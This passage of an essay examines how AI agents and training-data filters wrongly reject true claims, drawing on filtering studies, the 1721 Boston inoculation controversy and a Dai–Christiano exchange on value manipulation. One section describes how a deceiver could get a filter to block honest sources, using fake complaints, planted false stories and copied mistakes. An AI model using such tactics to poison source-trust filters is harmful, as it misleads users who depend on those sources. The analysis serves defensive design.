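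When the agent can't verify a claim, it can still say so and avoid risky actions that depend on the claim. An agent asked to help earthquake victims could donate to an organisation that was doing relief work long before the earthquake. That would keep the money from a fraudster's new website, but also from an honest group that local people set up that morning.

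## When a filter rejects correct information

Whether an agent should avoid donating to any charity that appeared after the earthquake depends on how many of the new charities are honest, and on how much harm would come from donating to a fraudulent one or rejecting an honest one.

### When to accept a claim

Accepting a claim here means acting on it. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the gain from accepting it if it is true, and C the loss from accepting it if it is false, both compared with rejecting it. Accepting then brings an average gain of pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when:

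p > C/(B + C)

The purchasing AI was about 95% sure that the comparison website was honest, and it stood to lose $5,000 if the site was dishonest. If the order would save $200, the AI should be at least 5,000/5,200, or 96%, sure before placing it. If the order would save $500, the threshold falls to 91%. The AI should therefore decline the first order and place the second, even though the evidence is the same.

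The threshold can also be very low. Suppose a stranger warns a mother that her tin of baby milk is contaminated. Throwing it away costs $25 if the warning is false and prevents harm worth, say, $50,000 if it is true. The threshold is then 0.05%, so she should throw the tin away even if she thinks the warning is almost certainly false.

### Most rejected claims may be true

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. Its filter rejects 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones.

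| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9,310 | 490 |
| False claims | 20 | 180 |

True claims made up 73% of what the filter rejected, because they far outnumbered false claims to begin with. The filter still looks very successful if we check only the claims it accepted, since just 0.2% of those were false.

The filter is worth using only if accepting a false claim does at least 2.7 times as much harm as accepting a true one does good. The threshold rule gives the same answer, because a rejected claim still has a 73% chance of being true, and the AI should reject it only if the threshold for acceptance is higher than that. Rejecting the claim would be right for a $5,000 payment but wrong for museum opening hours, if a wasted trip is about as bad as a missed visit.

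If 20% of the claims were false, the same filter would reject 1,800 false claims and 400 true ones. A filter that works well on a subject full of scams can therefore do harm on a subject where most people are honest.

Developers often run several filters in sequence, and each can reject more true claims. If their mistakes were independent, ten filters that each wrongly reject 5% of true claims would together remove about 40% of them.

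### Whose claims the filter rejects

A filter that rejects 5% of true claims on average can reject a much larger share from some groups of writers. If 9,000 of the 9,800 true claims came from one group and 800 from another, the filter could reject 2% of the first group's claims and 39% of the second's, and the average would still be 5%.

A filter is likely to reject some correct information because it can seldom check whether a claim is true. It has to rely on something easier to measure, such as whether other sources agree, how the text is written, or who wrote it. The filter may therefore reject the first report of a discovery because no other source agrees with it yet, or reject an expert's claim because she writes in dialect or has no degree.

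The best evidence comes from the filters that developers use to clean training text. It shows whose writing a filter removes when it judges by words and style, but it doesn't show directly how many true claims are lost, because these filters look for offensive or badly written pages, not false ones.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers had removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter removed 42% of the pages that a program classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared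 with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

The program's classifications were rough. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check pages from C4 that the same program had put in that category. The speakers found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% therefore partly reflects pages that the program misclassified as African American English.

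Newer filters that don't use word lists show a similar pattern. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of White Americans. In the filtered version of C4, native speakers thought 51% of the texts with features of the language were unlikely to have been written by one of its speakers. Some of these texts came from companies' social media accounts.

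### Style is a poor guide to truth

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which scores a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. For example, doubling local house prices raised the average score by only about one percentage point. The subject of the article mattered much more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

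The researchers also scored about 17,600 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as either reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. The filter would have given a low score to a pupil's accurate account of the school canteen and accepted a well-written false story about the election.

A deceiver can take advantage of this. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style raised its score on a filter meant to measure educational value. An honest writer is unlikely to do this, or even to know the filter exists.

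What counts as good style also depends on the examples developers choose. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), one filter gave higher scores to shorter texts because its examples of good text were short. The GPT-3 filter, by contrast, gave higher scores to longer articles.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages that mention people. Filters based on word lists or on detecting abuse generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Two filters that judged quality by resemblance to good text removed men more often. Those two were also bad at removing harmful text. One of them removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, which is worse than removing sentences at random. The flags were also unreliable, because a word list will flag harmless sentences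 about topics such as sex education.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters also often remove minority dialects and languages with little text online, because the software that identifies languages is unreliable for them. Losing accurate pages in these languages makes data voids more likely, and chatbots were already most likely to cite Russian propaganda in them.

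### Does removing bad text help?

Developers use these filters because they usually produce better models. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on an Arabic language model, acknowledges that filtering may have discarded some useful text, but calls the net effect "strongly positive" because it removed far more text that was useless.

Filtering may stop helping as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Very small models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better without any if they trained for long enough. Even adding pages with their words shuffled into random order could improve the larger models' predictions.

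Mohri and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text, not how well it told truth from falsehood. Shuffled words don't contradict anything, so a large model can learn which words go together and ignore the rest. But they expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if it reads often enough that the capital is Copenhagen. In a small check of web pages related to exam questions, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it, so they think such falsehoods are fairly rare. A deceiver would try to make them more common on the one subject he cares about.

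They also estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web archive would beat training on text selected by a standard filter only with about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest training run they knew of. Filtering will probably remain worthwhile until that much computing power is available. But their results suggest that developers with large models could reject less text for its style and concentrate on finding false text.

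### A true claim that Boston's doctors rejected

In the 1710s, an enslaved West African man named Onesimus told his enslaver, the Boston minister Cotton Mather, that he could not catch smallpox. People in Africa had put a little material from a smallpox sore into a cut in Onesimus's skin, which gave him a mild case and then protected him. Mather asked other Africans in Boston, who described the same practice. He also read a similar report from a doctor in Constantinople in the journal of the Royal Society in London. This was very strong testimony, because the witnesses in Boston and the doctor could not plausibly have agreed on a story.

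When smallpox reached Boston in 1721, Mather urged the town's doctors to try the method. Only Zabdiel Boylston was willing. William Douglass, the only doctor in town with a medical degree, attacked the idea in print and dismissed the African witnesses as liars. His better arguments were that nobody in Boston had tested the method, that it could kill, and that a person with even a mild case could infect others.

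Boylston inoculated about 240 people, and about 2% of them died. Among the nearly 6,000 people who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, about 14% died. This was not a controlled experiment, and the people who chose inoculation may have been healthier to begin with, but the difference was large. Douglass later accepted inoculation.

His filter had two faults. He gave the African witnesses no weight because of who they were, so he couldn't count their agreement with the accounts from Constantinople as evidence. He also treated the absence of tests in Boston as a reason to prevent one.

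### Why the mistake stays hidden

Town officials told Boylston to stop. If he had obeyed, Boston would have had no figures to compare, and Douglass would have had no reason to think he was wrong.

An AI that learns from its mistakes will learn much more from accepting false claims than from rejecting true ones. Accepting a false claim often has a visible result, such as a bogus charge on Rivlin's card, while rejecting a true claim usually has none, because nobody acts on it.

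For example, suppose an AI tests websites by following their advice. It keeps using a site as long as the site has been right at least as often as it has been wrong, and otherwise blocks it for good. A site that gives good advice 80% of the time will usually survive, but the AI will block it if its first piece of advice is wrong. In the long run the AI will block a quarter of these good sites and never discover its mistake, because it stops testing a site once it blocks it. Sites that are right only 30% of the time may start with a lucky run, but the AI keeps testing them, so it eventually corrects its mistake and blocks them all.

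The AI would not discover this from its own records, which cover only the sites it still uses, and those have done well. The problem gets worse if the AI counts each rejection as proof that the source was wrong, because a source it has misjudged once will then look less reliable with every new report. People with surprising news are most at risk of being misjudged because, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, one unlikely claim can destroy nearly all trust in an honest source.

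In Boston, one dissenting doctor was enough to produce the evidence. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, worry that most people may come to depend on AI agents with overlapping training data and similar goals, which could marginalize unconventional knowledge. If those agents all rejected the same true claim, there might be nobody left to test it.

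### Getting honest sources blocked

A deceiver who can't get his own claims past a filter can try to make it reject everyone else's. Suppose ten honest websites give a company's real phone number and six fraudulent ones give a scammer's. A majority vote picks the real number. If the scammer gets the filter to block five of the honest sites, his number wins six to five without his publishing anything new.

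He can use fake accounts to report the honest sites as fraudulent. If the filter blocks any source caught in a single falsehood, he can send a local newspaper a convincing false story and then report the newspaper for printing it. Methods for detecting copies look for shared mistakes, so if he copies an honest site's few mistakes onto his own pages, the honest site may look like part of his network.

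Deceivers can also exploit a low threshold for acting on warnings. The mother was right to throw away the baby milk on a stranger's word, but a rival manufacturer could spread the same warning to thousands of parents.

The AI can defend itself by treating a complaint as testimony, with a source and a possible motive. It can ask for a specific error that it can check, and lower its trust only on the subject concerned. Well-established trust also helps protect a source from being discredited. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, says that Germany tried to discredit the BBC during the Second World War because Germans no longer believed their own government's propaganda. He thinks such attacks work only when people already have little trust in the source. A new website lacks this protection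 because people don't trust it yet.

### People who change their minds

Some deception tries to change people's values rather than their beliefs about facts, such as a phone number. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked Paul Christiano in an online exchange how an AI assistant could protect its user from this. Dai imagined an attacker who tells his own AI to hold friendly conversations with Christiano, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopts a particular moral theory and starts to spread it.

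Dai considered a filter in which Christiano's assistant would model what Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual as a sign that an attacker was controlling or influencing him. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the filter would have to predict those changes too. If Dai reached a conclusion that the model hadn't predicted, his own assistant might warn him that sending it to Christiano would increase his risk of being blocked, and he might keep it to himself. Moral and philosophical progress would come to depend more on which ideas the filters predicted and less on what people had worked out.

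He also feared that this could become permanent. People would need to work together to improve a bad filter, but the filter might treat their suggestions as attempts to manipulate it.

Christiano replied that he meant for the assistant to judge a message by its likely effects rather than by whether it sounds like its sender. If the message would lead the reader to a false conclusion, the assistant can explain the mistake. An assistant as capable as the attacker's AI should also be able to predict which way each message will push the reader, and to notice if the errors keep pushing the reader in the same direction.

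This works well when the assistant can recognise an error. Dai worried about philosophical arguments whose errors nobody yet knows how to detect. Christiano acknowledged that an attacker can write several natural-sounding messages and send only the most persuasive one. The assistant never sees the others, so it may not be able to tell a series of selected messages from an honest discussion that favours one side. He thought this would happen only when the right answer depended on things other people knew and the assistant didn't, or when people wanted to leave the question to a wider discussion. An AI that learns people's values from what they say is often in that position.

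Dai's objection seems right about any filter that treats a change of mind as suspicious in itself. It is weaker when the person can point to a reason that others can check. Douglass could have pointed to the death figures when he changed his mind about inoculation. Someone who has changed her mind about what makes a life go well may have no comparable evidence.

### Do people believe too little?

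Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than others suppose, and his account suggests that they err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. He starts with chimpanzees, which generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust others. If our ancestors were similar, humans began as sceptics and became more open as they got better at checking what others told them. He calls the result "open vigilance", because checking makes it safe to listen.

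He also cites dozens of experiments in which people changed their minds in the right direction, though "maybe not enough", after hearing a good argument or facts from an authority they trusted. He knows of only two documented cases in which a correction made people more confident in their mistake.

Mercier's most interesting example is vaccination, which some people in every society have distrusted since doctors introduced it. Their reasons differ from place to place. In Britain people once said that vaccination would turn them into cows, and more recently many in the West have said that it causes autism. Mercier concludes that people first distrust vaccination because putting something related to a disease into a healthy baby seems like a bad idea, and then pick up whatever justification is available. If he is right, a filter that removed every false story about vaccines would leave much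 of the distrust in place.

Even so, this is a weak argument for relaxing an AI's filters, because the threshold rule depends on how much harm mistakes do as well as how many there are. A person who wrongly rejects a hundred useful tips worth $5 each has lost $500, which is less than Rivlin agreed to pay on one phone call.

Mercier also distinguishes beliefs that people act on from beliefs they merely profess. He points out that an employee with real evidence of a conspiracy would be frightened and keep quiet, whereas most conspiracy theorists discuss their theories openly. Many false beliefs do little damage because people don't act on them. But an AI agent with access to a bank account may act on any claim it accepts.

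Language models also lack the evolutionary history that Mercier's argument relies on. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards a predictor's answer even when they had information that it was always wrong. Mercier says that people judge plausible news mainly by its source, and that everything would stop working if journalists and others who pass it on became unreliable. Chatbots that summarise the web are taking over part of their job. His evidence is a good reason to measure how many true claims an AI rejects, but we can't infer the number from it.

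### Alternatives to deletion

Deleting a doubtful claim is simple but loses any information it contained. The AI could give the claim less weight instead. Suppose five independent sources report the same thing, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A filter that required a ratio of 3 would delete all five reports. Together, they multiply the odds by about 7.6, enough to raise a belief from 50% to 88%. The AI still has to cap their combined weight in case one person is behind all five, and it has to lower trust selectively. Pradhan and Goley's checklist made Claude Opus 4.5 rely less on impossible statistics, but it also made the model rely less on valid ones.

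The AI can also quarantine a claim by storing it with its provenance and the reason for rejecting it, but not using it in answers. If the reason turns out to be wrong, the AI can restore the claim. Developers can likewise restore training text that a filter wrongly removed, if they have kept it. Dodge and colleagues could find out what the word list had removed from C4 only because they could compare it with a version made without the list. Such comparisons are becoming harder because developers now tend not to publish their filtering programs or the results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports on language models. For AI agents, Marchal and colleagues recommend a record that shows how much weight the agent gave to conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion.

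Storing rejected claims doesn't show which ones are true, so somebody has to test a few. In the example with 10,000 claims, a designer who checked a random tenth of the 670 rejected ones would find that about 49 of the 67 she checked were true. She should also take separate samples for different languages and kinds of writer, because a single sample could miss a small group whose true claims the filter often rejects.

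An AI could test blocked websites in the same way. It could check ten more pieces of advice from each without acting on them, and restore any site that got at least six right. About 97% of the sites that are right 80% of the time would pass, compared with about 5% of those that are right 30% of the time. A patient fraudster would pass too, so a restored site should not immediately regain enough trust for a large payment. The test also works only for claims that can be checked against a known answer.

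Appeals let the rejected source supply the missing evidence. A new charity, for example, might send its registration documents or the name of a hospital it had supplied. But people can appeal only if they know about the rejection and have time to dispute it. The editor of a school newspaper will probably never learn that a filter left her articles out of a training set, while a fraudster with $5,000 at stake has a strong reason to appeal. A company that offers appeals should still check some rejections that nobody has complained about.

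The last alternative is to set the threshold for each action instead of each claim. Suppose the right phone number would save Rivlin $20 worth of time, and the wrong one would cost him $768. An agent calling and paying on his behalf would need to be more than 97% sure of the number. A chatbot could be much less sure and still show him the number, if it said where the number came from and told him to check it against his booking. Similarly, removing a website from search results for a day needs less evidence than deleting it from the only copy of an archive.

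Reversible actions can also produce evidence the AI lacks. In the care home, the AI put the chance that residents like early nights at 66% after hearing from the care worker. That isn't high enough to justify cancelling the evening activities permanently. But the AI could offer later bedtimes for a week, with the staff's agreement, and let each resident choose. If the care worker was right, most residents would still go to bed at seven.
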